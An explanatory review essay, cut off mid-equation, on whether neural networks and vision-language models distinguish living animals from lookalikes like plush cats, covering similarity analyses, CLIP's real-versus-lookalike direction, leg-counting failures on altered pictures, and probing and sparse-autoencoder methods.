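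The version trained to separate animals from objects, without lookalikes in the training set, is the closest to a cat-or-toy classifier tested on an unfamiliar kind of toy. It has only two outputs, and the correlation between two lists of two numbers is 1 or −1 unless the numbers in a list are equal. Every dissimilarity is therefore 0 or 2, and the similarity matrix shows only which pictures received the same label.

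This makes it possible to estimate how the network labelled the lookalikes. If it labelled all the animals and ordinary objects correctly, the share of lookalikes it labelled "animal" was

$$\frac{0.38}{1.62+0.38}=0.19$$

On that assumption, it correctly labelled about four in five lookalikes as objects, although its additional training included none. The same calculation gives 18% labelled "animal" for the version trained to classify lookalikes as objects, and about 74% for the version trained to classify them as animals. Training the network to classify lookalikes as objects therefore made almost no difference.

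Four in five is a respectable result when animal features point to the wrong answer. But the network could have relied on a hard glossy surface or the style of the photograph, and the similarity matrix doesn't show which cue it used. Texture bias doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because reducing it in the stylised network left the distances almost unchanged. However, a preference for shape could also favour the answer "object" for many household lookalikes, because a cow mug still has the overall shape of a mug.

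Only CLIP had no overall bias towards animals or objects. Its average distances could mean that each lookalike lay halfway between the categories, or that some lay with the animals and others with the objects. The researchers also ran the nine original lookalikes through a captioning program built on CLIP. Seven captions mentioned both an animal and an object, but only four described the object as animal-shaped. The program described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, and another lookalike as a large owl sitting on a table.

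CLIP's training on captions, in which people often call a toy cat a "cat", may explain the difference between CLIP and AlexNet, but the two networks also differ in design and in the amount of data they learned from. The researchers also used different kinds of layers, taking the encoding that CLIP produces for a picture but the scores that AlexNet gives to its labels. In VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, the match with the animal-bias pattern had been higher shortly before the label scores. However, the researchers found similar but smaller effects in AlexNet's second-to-last layer, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

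Most of these networks are old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG-19 from 2014, and both are far simpler than current models that process pictures and text. The 2024 competition of Brain-Score, a platform that compares models with brain data, provides some broader evidence. According to Duyck and colleagues, the organisers tested a diverse collection of models with these pictures and found a consistent object bias. The bias is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to AlexNet, but this result doesn't establish how the models of 2026 represent lookalikes. Cohen and colleagues' RoLA, a dataset of real things and lookalikes, allows a more direct test of vision-language models.

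### From cow mugs to plush cats

The lookalikes Bracci's team names in its text are household objects (a mug, a kettle, slippers and an earring). Duyck's team gives a cuddly toy as an example of a lookalike, but it reports its test pictures only by broad category and doesn't say how many show plush toys. The averages therefore don't show how the networks represented plush toys.

A cow mug is easier for a classifier to identify as an object than a plush cat is, because it has the handle and open top of a familiar kind of object. ImageNet has a label for coffee mugs. A plush cat has no such second shape, so a classifier has to identify it as an object from its material, proportions and construction. A network might therefore have a strong object bias for animal-shaped mugs and a weak one, or none, for plush animals.

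ImageNet's labels also affect what the results can show about stuffed toys. The dataset labels teddy bears separately from several species of living bear, and piggy banks separately from pigs. A network trained on ImageNet has already learned to label at least some lookalikes differently from the animals they resemble. It may have learned to associate "teddy bear" with plush fabric and stitching, which a plush cat also has.

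This training doesn't require an object bias. It penalises a network for confusing teddy bears with brown bears, but the labels don't specify that a teddy bear is more like a mug than like a bear. A network could represent the two kinds of bear as similar and still tell them apart. Even so, if an ImageNet network groups a plush rabbit with objects, it may be generalising from teddy bears rather than having learned from living animals alone what a toy lacks.

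Both teams used basic ImageNet networks that had already been trained with these labels. A better test for our purposes would be to train two networks from scratch, one with teddy bears and other animal-shaped objects among its training images and one without, and then compare how they represent plush cats and rabbits. If only the first network had an object bias, the bias would depend on training on labelled lookalikes.

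### What visual cortex tracks

Brains and networks seem to represent animacy similarly in response to ordinary photographs. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compared brain scans from five people with activity in three networks, including AlexNet. It tested whether a change between pictures, such as from less to more animate, had corresponding effects in both. On its measure, 0 is perfect correspondence and 1 is chance. Animacy scored 0.39, the best of any property in the main comparison, and the next best scored 0.52.

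In ordinary photographs, things that look like animals nearly always are animals. A brain region that tracks animal appearance and a network that tracks something else about animals would therefore agree on almost every picture, so this agreement doesn't show that they track the same thing. The lookalikes can test whether they do, much as cue-conflict cases test which cue a classifier uses.

In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022) separated five properties at once: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move and being unpredictable. They used an automatic search to choose 128 pictures, including plush toys, robots, plants and human organs, in which these properties were as independent as possible. The highest correlation between any two properties was 0.36.

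Nineteen people viewed the pictures during brain recordings and later rated how animate each thing was. Every property except being alive explained a significant part of the brain's response, but being alive and having agency mattered most to the ratings. Jozwik and colleagues note that life is hidden and hard to assess, so a visual system might instead represent more accessible properties that go with it. The null result for life fits the results with cow mugs, though a null result in 19 people doesn't prove that the brain's visual areas carry no information about life.

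Visual cortex can also represent real animals as inanimate. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate things using activity in this region, then applied it to 12 kinds of animal, people and some inanimate things. On average, it placed reptiles and insects on the inanimate side. How animate a species appeared in the brain activity depended both on how much it looked like an animal and on how far people thought it could think and feel.

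Ritchie, Zeman and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* that much of this ordering comes from resemblance to human faces and bodies. This would help explain why a mug with eyes and a mouth ends up near the animals while some living creatures do not.

### A problem for both interpretations

The networks' object bias supports the semantic interpretation less than it seems to. The networks separate most lookalikes from animals, which correctly divides non-living things from living ones, though no one trained them to make that distinction. But a network that recognises mugs by their handles would also separate the cow mug from the cow. Its similarity matrix would show the separation, but not whether the network makes it because only the cow is alive.

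The results also complicate the pattern-matching interpretation. High-level visual cortex appears to group pictures largely by surface cues, such as eyes and limbs, yet people know that a cow mug isn't alive and can say so within a second. A system can therefore group things by appearance at one stage and still, as a whole, distinguish animals from objects that look like them.

Similarity matrices mainly reflect large differences, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose a network encodes each picture as two numbers. The first measures how animal-like the shape is, from 0 to 10, and the second is 1 for a living thing and 0 for anything else. A living cat would be (10, 1), a plush cat (10, 0) and a cushion (0, 0).

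The plush cat is 1 unit from the living cat and 10 units from the cushion by ordinary distance, so the network has a strong animal bias. Yet a classifier that uses only the second number will separate living cats from toys perfectly. Conversely, if the first number measured how soft and fabric-covered a thing was, the plush cat would be close to the cushion, and the network would have an object bias even without the second number.

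Similarity to people is therefore an ambiguous standard. VGG-19 is more similar to the way people arrange the images than to their visual cortex. An AlexNet trained to have an animal bias became more similar to visual cortex, but it did so by learning an answer that people would reject if asked what is alive. To find out whether a network represents life, researchers have to look directly for the smaller difference between animals and objects that look like them, and check whether the network's answers depend on that difference.

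### One picture, two objects

An object bias or an animal bias might still come from simple visual features, since animals and objects differ in shape, curvature and texture. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) tried to remove those differences with *visual anagrams*, computer-generated pictures that look like a different thing when rotated. One looks like a dog or a boot, and another like an elephant or a sofa. Both views have the same pixels, so nearly all their simple features are the same too.

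The researchers chose six anagrams that were recognisable both ways from several thousand candidates. In the first experiment, people saw five pictures for one second and then a blank screen for three. When the pictures returned, one had changed, and people had to find it. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when the change was between an animate and an inanimate thing, for instance when a boot rather than a dog replaced a rabbit. The boot and the dog were the same picture, and nobody had mentioned animacy. The difference was 4.7 points in a second experiment, in which people did not match the pictures to names beforehand.

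In four further visual search experiments, people found a picture faster when it differed in animacy from the pictures around it. The advantage was 108 and 124 milliseconds in the two experiments where they had to locate the target, and 94 and 79 milliseconds in the two where they had to say whether it was present.

Because rotating a picture changes its orientation, the researchers repeated the search task with featureless silhouettes of the anagrams. The 145 participants gained 76 milliseconds from the anagrams but only 2 from the silhouettes, which was not significant. The advantage also disappeared in a final experiment that replaced the pictures with written words such as "dog" and "boot", so knowing which words name animals was not enough to produce the effect.

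Boger and Firestone conclude that vision represents animacy itself, beyond the simpler features that usually go with it. They acknowledge that all their animals were natural and all their other objects were made by people, so the relevant difference could be between natural and manufactured things. The visual system could instead be detecting upright faces and bodies. Such a detector would respond to the dog but not the boot, even though the pixels are the same, and the silhouettes would not reveal this because they have no faces.

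The anagrams also don't separate being alive from looking like an animal. The dog resembles an animal and depicts one, while the boot does neither, so an animal bias and an object bias predict the same result. The experiments are strong evidence that people's visual processing goes beyond counting patches of fur or measuring curvature, but they don't show whether that processing would treat a plush dog as a dog or as a boot.

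The same search task could help answer that if an experimenter hid a plush cat among living animals in some trials and among boots and sofas in others. If search follows the bias in visual cortex, people should take longer to find the plush cat among the animals than among the objects, even though they could say at once that it isn't alive.

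## Do vision-language models separate real things from lookalikes?

A network can place a plush cat near living cats and still encode the difference between them. Cohen and colleagues looked for that difference in CLIP using their RoLA ("Real or Lookalike") dataset. It has about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of lookalikes. Twelve of its 16 categories are animals, including cats, and the other four are bikes, cars, houses and aeroplanes. The lookalikes include toys, sculptures and drawings, as well as *pareidolia*, where something such as a cloud happens to resemble something in the category.

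CLIP encodes text and pictures into the same 512-dimensional space, so it can classify a picture without further training. The researchers wrote two short texts, or *prompts*, for each category and gave each picture the label of the closer prompt. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For cats, the best pair was "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat". Across all the categories, this wording classified 81% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 58% for labeling every picture a lookalike.

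### A direction computed without cats

The researchers then looked for a direction in the embedding space along which pictures change from real to lookalike. To test it on cats, they computed the direction from the other 15 categories.

The first step is to average the embeddings of the real dogs, average those of the lookalike dogs, and subtract one average from the other. For any category $k$, the difference is

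$$\mathbf{d}_k = \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{lookalike},k} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{real},k}$$

Whatever real and lookalike dogs have in common, such as the shape of the muzzle, largely cancels out. The difference may still contain accidents of the dog pictures. If most of the toy dogs were brown, for example, brownness would be part of it. The second step therefore averages the differences for all the categories except cats:

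$$\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{(-\text{cat})} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k\neq \text{cat}} \mathbf{d}_k$$

An accident that affects only one category shrinks in this average, while anything that sets lookalikes apart in most categories remains. The last step scores a cat picture by how closely its embedding $\mathbf{e}$ follows the direction:

$$s = \mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{(-\text{cat})}$$

The picture counts as a lookalike if $s$ reaches a threshold, and as real otherwise. This is the same kind of classifier as $s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e} + b$, with the direction as the weights, but no cat pictures influenced those weights. The researchers repeated the procedure, leaving out each category in turn.

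The direction alone classified 87.82% of the pictures correctly, clearly better than the best pair of prompts. The threshold, 0.22, was the best of several the researchers tried, and they don't describe choosing it on separate pictures. Picking the best threshold afterwards makes a score somewhat higher than it would be on new pictures, but this can hardly explain a 30-point lead over always answering "lookalike".

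They also combined the direction with the prompts. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the embedding of a prompt, the shifted prompt is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{p}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{p} \pm \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{(-\text{cat})}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the direction counts. Without the shift, the best single prompt for real things scored 69%, and the best for lookalikes scored 58%, no better than always answering "lookalike". With it, single prompts reached about 95% when $\alpha$ was around 0.75.

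Shifting both prompts in a pair also helped. The pair that used "cat pareidolia" as its lookalike prompt rose from 61% to 94%, while the pair that had been best rose from 81% to 89%. The direction is probably supplying most of the information, since a badly worded pair ended up scoring higher than a well-worded one.

The 95% figure needs replication more than the others do. It again uses the best value of $\alpha$. The published formula for single prompts also moves the "real" prompt towards the lookalikes, which is the opposite of what the formula for pairs does. With the published labelling rule, this would reverse most answers, so the paper presumably contains a misprint.

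### Retrieved pictures and shifted captions

The same shift improves image search. Cohen and colleagues used prompts to retrieve the five closest pictures for each category from Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned web images. Paid workers then labelled each picture as a real member of the category, a lookalike or something else. The table shows the percentage labelled real before and after the prompt was shifted, next to the prompt's accuracy in the earlier classification task.

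| Prompt for the real thing | Classification, paired with the best lookalike prompt | Retrieval before shift | Retrieval after shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a real cat | 81 | 66.3 | 83.3 |
| A photo of a cat | 78 | 54.0 | 86.0 |
| An image of a real cat | 73 | 44.0 | 82.6 |
| An image of cat | 65 | 23.7 | 82.6 |
| cat | 58 | 23.1 | 77.7 |

The researchers give these retrieval scores margins of error of about 4 to 5 points, which are probably too narrow. With five pictures for each of 16 categories, each prompt has only 80 pictures, so a score of 66% has a 95% margin of about 10 points. Most of the gains in the table are still much larger than that.

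The gains were less even for lookalike prompts. "An image of a cat look-alike" improved from 36.9% to 72.1%, but "An artificial cat" improved only from 46.3% to 52.5%, which could be chance.

Bare category names scored low in the retrieval test, mostly returning pictures that people did not label as real members of the category. This is surprising, because a plain word can have a strong default reading in CLIP. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) compared the embedding of "a face" with those of several more specific phrases, and "a human face" was the closest in both versions of CLIP tested. One might expect "cat" to favour living cats in the same way.

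The researchers also moved the embeddings of retrieved pictures along the direction in small steps and noted each time the nearest picture in the collection changed. When they started from lookalikes and moved towards the real side, the nearest picture showed a real thing after one change in about half of cases, and after two changes in most. Large shifts sometimes led to pictures from a different category. People disagreed most about visually similar animals, such as cats and tigers.

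Adding the direction to a picture's embedding also changed its caption. A captioning program that receives only CLIP's embedding first described a picture of a real cat as "Cat sitting on the floor and eating bowl". The caption stayed the same when the researchers added the direction to the embedding once, without changing the picture. Adding it twice gave a caption about a cat in a bowl as a "cute idea for a small table", adding it three times gave "Cat in a pot ceramic cat", and adding it four times gave "Cat in a pot ceramic".

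A similar shift turned a caption about a spider's web into one about a handmade sculpture of a spider. Shifting in the other direction turned "3d rendering of a chameleon" into a caption about a close-up of a green and tan chameleon, and shifting further produced a question about types of amphibian. These are four selected examples, with no overall score. The original caption in the cat example already mentioned a bowl, so the shift may have changed the material of the bowl as much as the nature of the cat.

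### What could the direction be tracking?

The direction's success on cats can't depend on cues that only cats have, but a more general cue would transfer just as well. Drawings have outlines and flat colours whatever they depict, and toys and sculptures have manufactured surfaces. Cohen and colleagues reduced this risk by varying material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting. The alligator statues, for instance, come in several colours and finishes. But they don't list backgrounds among the things they varied. If the real animals are mostly outdoors and the lookalikes are mostly in rooms or on plain white, that difference will appear in nearly every category, and the averaging won't remove it.

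The results in the table above suggest that picture style matters a good deal. Replacing "photo" with "image" in the prompt lowers classification accuracy by 8 or 13 points, while removing "real" lowers it by 3 or 8. In retrieval, the losses are 22 or 30 points for "photo" and 12 or 20 for "real". The word "photo" helps more than "real" in every comparison. That makes sense if many of the errors involve drawings, but "photo" would not help distinguish a real cat from a plush one, since both can be photographed.

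The direction is also unlikely to represent being alive. Four of the 15 or 16 categories behind it contain nothing alive, and a real car differs from a toy car in size, material and function. A direction that works for both cats and cars might represent being a genuine member of a category, being a copy, or being made of plastic. Cohen and colleagues claim only a distinction between real things and lookalikes, so this doesn't undermine their result, but it limits how far the result can support the semantic interpretation of a cat-or-toy classifier, which requires a state that represents a *living* cat.

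Pooling different kinds of lookalike creates a further problem, because the researchers don't report separate scores for toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. Suppose 140 of the 700 lookalikes were toys, and the direction correctly classified 90% of the real things and 95% of the other lookalikes but only half of the toys. Overall accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.90\times 500 + 0.95\times 560 + 0.50\times 140}{1{,}200} = 0.877$$

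This is almost exactly the reported figure, yet the classifier would do no better than chance on toys. The numbers are invented, and the direction may do much better than this on toys, but we can't determine that from the overall score.

Vision-language models may classify chance resemblances especially easily because they miss the resemblance, not because they can tell real animals from false ones. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) tested CLIP on pictures of clouds in which people see animals, and CLIP detected no animals in any of them. If CLIP encodes such a picture simply as a cloud, the encoding will differ from those of real cats without representing any resemblance to a cat. A plush cat is harder to separate from a real one because CLIP does recognise it as cat-like.

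Computing the direction without cats doesn't remove them from CLIP's training data, either. The direction may read out a distinction that people had already written into the captions. It would then still be part of what CLIP learned, but its transfer from dogs to cats would be less impressive than transfer by a network that had never processed a toy cat.

RoLA is therefore good evidence against the narrowest pattern-matching explanations, in which each category has its own list of cues. But it doesn't distinguish between a model that uses a general cue for manufactured or drawn things and one that represents whether a thing is real.

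### Controls that would narrow it down

Computing a separate direction for each kind of lookalike would be the most informative addition. If a direction computed only from drawings also separated plush animals from living ones, drawing style could not explain its success. If it failed, the pooled direction would probably combine unrelated cues. If a direction computed only from the 12 animals represents life, it should separate real cars from toy cars poorly.

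A second check would apply the direction to things that don't resemble animals, such as a plain ceramic mug, a cushion and a living plant. The mug and cushion are manufactured, but they are a real mug and a real cushion. They would score as lookalikes if the direction tracked manufactured surfaces, but should not if it tracked imitation.

An experimenter could control for background and camera by photographing living and plush cats in the same rooms under the same lights. Material is harder to vary alone, because a real cat can't be made of polyester, but computer graphics can do it. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) varies an object's material, shape and illumination separately, using a renderer that simulates the behaviour of light, for 3,000 trials on how glossy or metallic things look. An experimenter could give one cat model either cat fur or plush pile and leave its pose and surroundings unchanged,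 though the images would still show a computer model and not a living animal.

Among studies using physical objects, *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) is probably the closest to a comparison of cats and stuffed toys. It tests how vision-language models describe ordinary tools and 3D-printed plastic copies. Like plush toys, the copies have a similar shape to the originals but a different material. However, each set has only ten objects, and none is an animal.

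All of these tests would need thresholds and values of $\alpha$ chosen on pictures that play no part in the final score.

### New names for altered things

Vision-language models newer than CLIP (2021) can answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences, so an experimenter can ask them whether a cat is alive. There appears to be no published test from 2026 that specifically measures whether they can tell living cats from plush ones, and the available evidence comes from partly similar tasks.

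One of them concerns how far a model will extend a new word. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 19,176 generated images based on 90 things. Thirty are familiar, among them a Siamese cat. Another 30 either combine two familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, or have a strange texture, such as crochet or bird feathers. The last 30 resemble nothing that exists. Each has an invented name and a series of altered versions, in which the same change builds up over as many as 20 steps. The changes include removing or adding parts, deforming the shape and replacing the texture.

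The researchers showed five models the original with its new name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate whether the same name could apply to both, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of the same kind.

Models and people largely agreed about which changes mattered most. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming shapes, people's average ratings had fallen below 3, while most of the models still gave ratings between 4 and 6, extending the new names to things that people rejected.

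Part of this may be a general tendency to agree. When the researchers gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, its most common rating was 3, but it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. A person would be expected to give a 1 or 2. The models are also fairly old and small by 2026 standards (the two commercial ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). When the researchers checked 100 of the more complex image edits, 18 were faulty.

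For stuffed toys, the most relevant change is texture, since a plush cat has much of a real cat's shape but a different surface. Tür and colleagues found that models and people were closely aligned on texture changes, which is some evidence that the models are not unusually insensitive to materials. But people also call plush cats "cats", so whether a model uses that name for a toy is a poor measure of whether it distinguishes toys from real cats.

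The participants' ratings also depended on whether they knew what the object was. By the last step, they rated altered versions of invented objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings hardly differed. Tür and colleagues connect this with *psychological essentialism*, the theory that people think a hidden nature determines what belongs to a category, whatever its members look like. On their account, the models mostly track visual similarity. A simpler explanation could be that people have seen many turtles and can recognise a badly altered one, but have seen an invented object only once.

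### Animals with an extra leg

A five-legged dog poses a similar problem to a plush cat, because most of the picture fits a familiar animal but one visible feature does not. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They discarded unclear pictures by hand, then asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had.

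The models' average accuracy at counting legs in the altered animal pictures was 2.12%. On a smaller set of unaltered pictures, which also included logos, flags and game boards, the same models identified every subject and got every count right. If they had been tested only on normal animals, they would have seemed to be counting legs, when they could have recognised each animal and recalled its usual number.

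Across all the kinds of altered picture in the study, about 76% of answers gave the familiar but wrong response. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, so the background contributed to the mistakes. A probe trained on the activity of the models' image encoders reached 95.26% on leg counting, so the information about the extra leg was evidently available, whether or not the models used it.

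Newer models do better but remain far behind people. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Each question had four possible answers.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
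| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best on altered pictures of the six models shown in detail | not reported separately here | 64.6% |

About 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures gave the usual count. The rise from 2% to nearly 50% doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different objects and alterations. The models averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions aren't the main reason for the higher figure.

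Models returned the usual count much more often when a part was missing (64% to 67%) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). This could matter for toys, because a plush cat lacks things that a living cat has, such as separate hairs or moisture in the eyes, and their absence is part of the evidence that it isn't alive. A model that fills in missing details from its knowledge of cats could overlook that evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

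Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the questions made almost no difference, so the wording was not the cause and the models must have recognised the animal from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted improved accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been altered. Most tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off, and switching it on for four models added only 3.8 points.

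Examples in the prompt can help more than warnings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 solved examples before the question. The examples mixed normal and altered pictures and covered different answers equally often. Over five tasks, including leg counting, 16 examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 points on normal ones. This difference suggests that the examples did more than teach the model how to format an answer, which should have raised both scores by similar amounts.

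The researchers also blocked the model from using the parts of its internal encoding of the picture that seemed to identify the animal. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking an equal number of randomly chosen parts helped less. The model had apparently been basing its answer on recognizing the animal as, say, a peacock, even when it could have used the legs in the picture.

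Vo and colleagues found no benefit from examples. They tested different models from those in the later study by Wang and colleagues, where small models gained less than large ones, so the conflict may come from the models, the choice of examples or both. Even in the later study, examples did not reliably help models count eight or more plain shapes. Examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has, without giving it a new one.

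Extra training has had narrower effects. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models on simple computer drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals, with the number of legs varied. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on altered logos, flags and other objects were smaller and less consistent. Similarly, a model trained until it stopped mistaking plush toys for cats might still sometimes mistake glass or china toys for cats.

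None of these errors fits a model that only matches local textures. To answer "four" for a five-legged dog, a model has to recognise a dog and apply something it has learned about dogs, but it then gives too little weight to the animal in the image. The same bias could make a model call a plush cat alive because cats are alive, even if its encoding of the image contained clear evidence of stitching.

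### Resemblance and wrong materials

Models can also be misled when two different animals look alike. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested whether 18 models could tell if two pictures showed the same individual. Its hardest test paired pictures of different animals that another image network represented similarly, so that they matched in pose, lighting and background. Seventeen models scored below chance on this test, which means they were following resemblance rather than guessing. A specialised program for identifying individual animals also failed, which suggests the difficulty isn't limited to models trained with language.

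Among the newer tests, the closest to the contrast between fur and plush uses objects made of the wrong material. For part of the *SABRE* benchmark, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of 100 familiar objects, giving a ceramic mug a furry surface, for example. For each case, they asked four yes-or-no questions, covering the expected material and the strange one in both the original and the edited picture. A case counted as correct only if a model answered all four correctly, which random answers would achieve about 6% of the time. Six recent models scored between 28% and 52%, with GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 scoring lowest.

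These scores are weak evidence of how often models misjudge materials in general, because Lan and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly in a first round. But they show that current models can miss a surface change that human reviewers confirmed was visible. The same four-question format would work with matched pictures of a living cat and a plush one, with the model asked whether each picture shows a living animal and whether it shows a toy.

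## What can be learned from inside the model?

Nearly every test so far has measured a model's answers or how it groups pictures. Researchers can also record every number that a neural network computes between the picture and the answer, change some of those numbers, and run the remaining layers again. The semantic interpretation is a claim about the model's internal state, so these methods can test it more directly than test scores can.

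### Reading a property with a probe

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activity of a finished network. For each labelled picture, the researcher records the list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer. The probe then estimates the probability that the picture shows something alive:

$$P(\text{alive}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

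Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ without changing the network. The direction in CLIP that separates real things from lookalikes works in much the same way.

If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the layer carries information correlated with being alive, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, where $h_1$ is 1 when fabric is visible and $h_2$ is 1 when the picture shows a living cat, and both are otherwise 0. The final layer computes $s = 0.5 - h_1$ and outputs "living cat" when $s$ is positive. A probe that reads $h_2$ will always be right, but the network will classify a living cat in a jumper as a toy, and changing $h_2$ will never change its output.

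CLIP quite likely contains unused information of this kind. Its training on captions rewarded it for encoding whatever people write about pictures, and a cat-or-toy classifier built on top may need only a small part of that. The five-legged dogs are a real example, since a probe could recover the number of legs from the image encoders of models that nearly always gave the wrong count.

To apply Harding's test for use, a researcher erases the information. With $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ for the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the altered activity is

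$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

If erasing the life direction leaves the classifier as accurate as before, the classifier didn't need that direction. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the directions for life and fabric may overlap. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, erasing the life direction also removes $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the fabric signal. The classifier might then fail only because it has lost most of that signal.

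### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself. A linear probe with 512 weights and a constant can fit any labelling of up to 513 pictures, unless their embeddings line up in a special way. More flexible probes can fit labellings of far more pictures.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, in work on language models. In a *control task*, the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

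For cats and toys, the researcher would assign each individual cat and each toy to group A or group B by tossing a coin, train the probe on some photographs of each, and test it on others. A probe that scores 96% on "alive" and 60% on the random groups has a selectivity of 36 points. A probe that scores 98% on "alive" and 95% on the random groups has a selectivity of 3 points, so its 98% is weak evidence that the model represents "alive".

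Control tasks don't protect against surface cues, though. A probe that detects plush will do well on "alive" and badly on the random groups, because plush predicts whether something is alive but not which random group it is in. The probe will therefore have high selectivity even though it detects only plush.

### Probing for what can't be seen

In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 278 attributes, including some that aren't directly visible in a photograph, such as being alive or tasting good. For each of 1,854 kinds of object, they averaged the embeddings of all its photographs and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which attributes it has. They tested each probe on kinds of object it had not been trained on.

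Their score starts from $F_1$, which combines the share of a probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They then subtract the $F_1$ a probe would get from the attribute's frequency alone. This correction is simpler than a control task.

| Network | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | None | 15.4 |
| ViT-MAE | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 35.6 |
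| Swin-V2 | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 47.0 |
| CLIP, image side | Matching pictures with captions | 48.4 |
| SigLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text only | 49.8 |

The networks trained on pictures alone did surprisingly well. Their best scores were comparable to those of language models, even on attributes that describe how an object is used or what is generally known about it, such as "is eaten" or "grows on trees".

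Oneata and colleagues point out that the things that taste good or taste sweet are all kinds of food, and food is recognisable by sight. Similarly, "eats grass" applies to a group of animals. A probe could get most of these right by detecting the broad category, so its success is not enough to conclude that a network trained only to fill in hidden parts of pictures has learned what food tastes like.

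To see how far this goes, they measured how much of each attribute's list of objects fell within one broad category, and correlated that with the probes' scores. The correlation was 0.59 for CLIP, the highest of any network, so this overlap with categories accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between attributes ($0.59^2 = 0.35$). The rest may not reflect knowledge of the hidden attribute either, since dangerous things could look alike across categories. Even the untrained network scored 15.4, so part of the probes' success requires no learning by the network.

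GPT-4o's judgements add more uncertainty. When Oneata and colleagues checked ten attributes, GPT-4o had confirmed 94% to 100% of the cases that people had originally listed. That check would catch attributes GPT-4o missed but not ones it wrongly added, and GPT-4o raised the number of things labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335.

The experiment would be closer to our question if it included plastic fruit, which imitates food as a plush cat imitates a cat. A probe for "tastes good" that responds equally to a real apple and a plastic one is detecting appearance. The researchers averaged the pictures of each kind of thing, so the probes never had to distinguish a real thing from an imitation of it. A probe for "alive" needs to be tested on that distinction, with toys, statues and plants as well as cats.

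### Breaking activity into features

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's activity into parts without labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each part responds to.

Such a method helps because the individual numbers in a network rarely stand for just one thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues show one that responds strongly to both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is that a network encodes more properties than it has numbers by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

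The autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied one to a version of CLIP that divides a picture into patches and encodes each patch as 768 numbers. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the numbers of one patch. The autoencoder turns them into a longer list $\mathbf{f}$, here with 24,576 entries, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from it:

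$$\mathbf{f} = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

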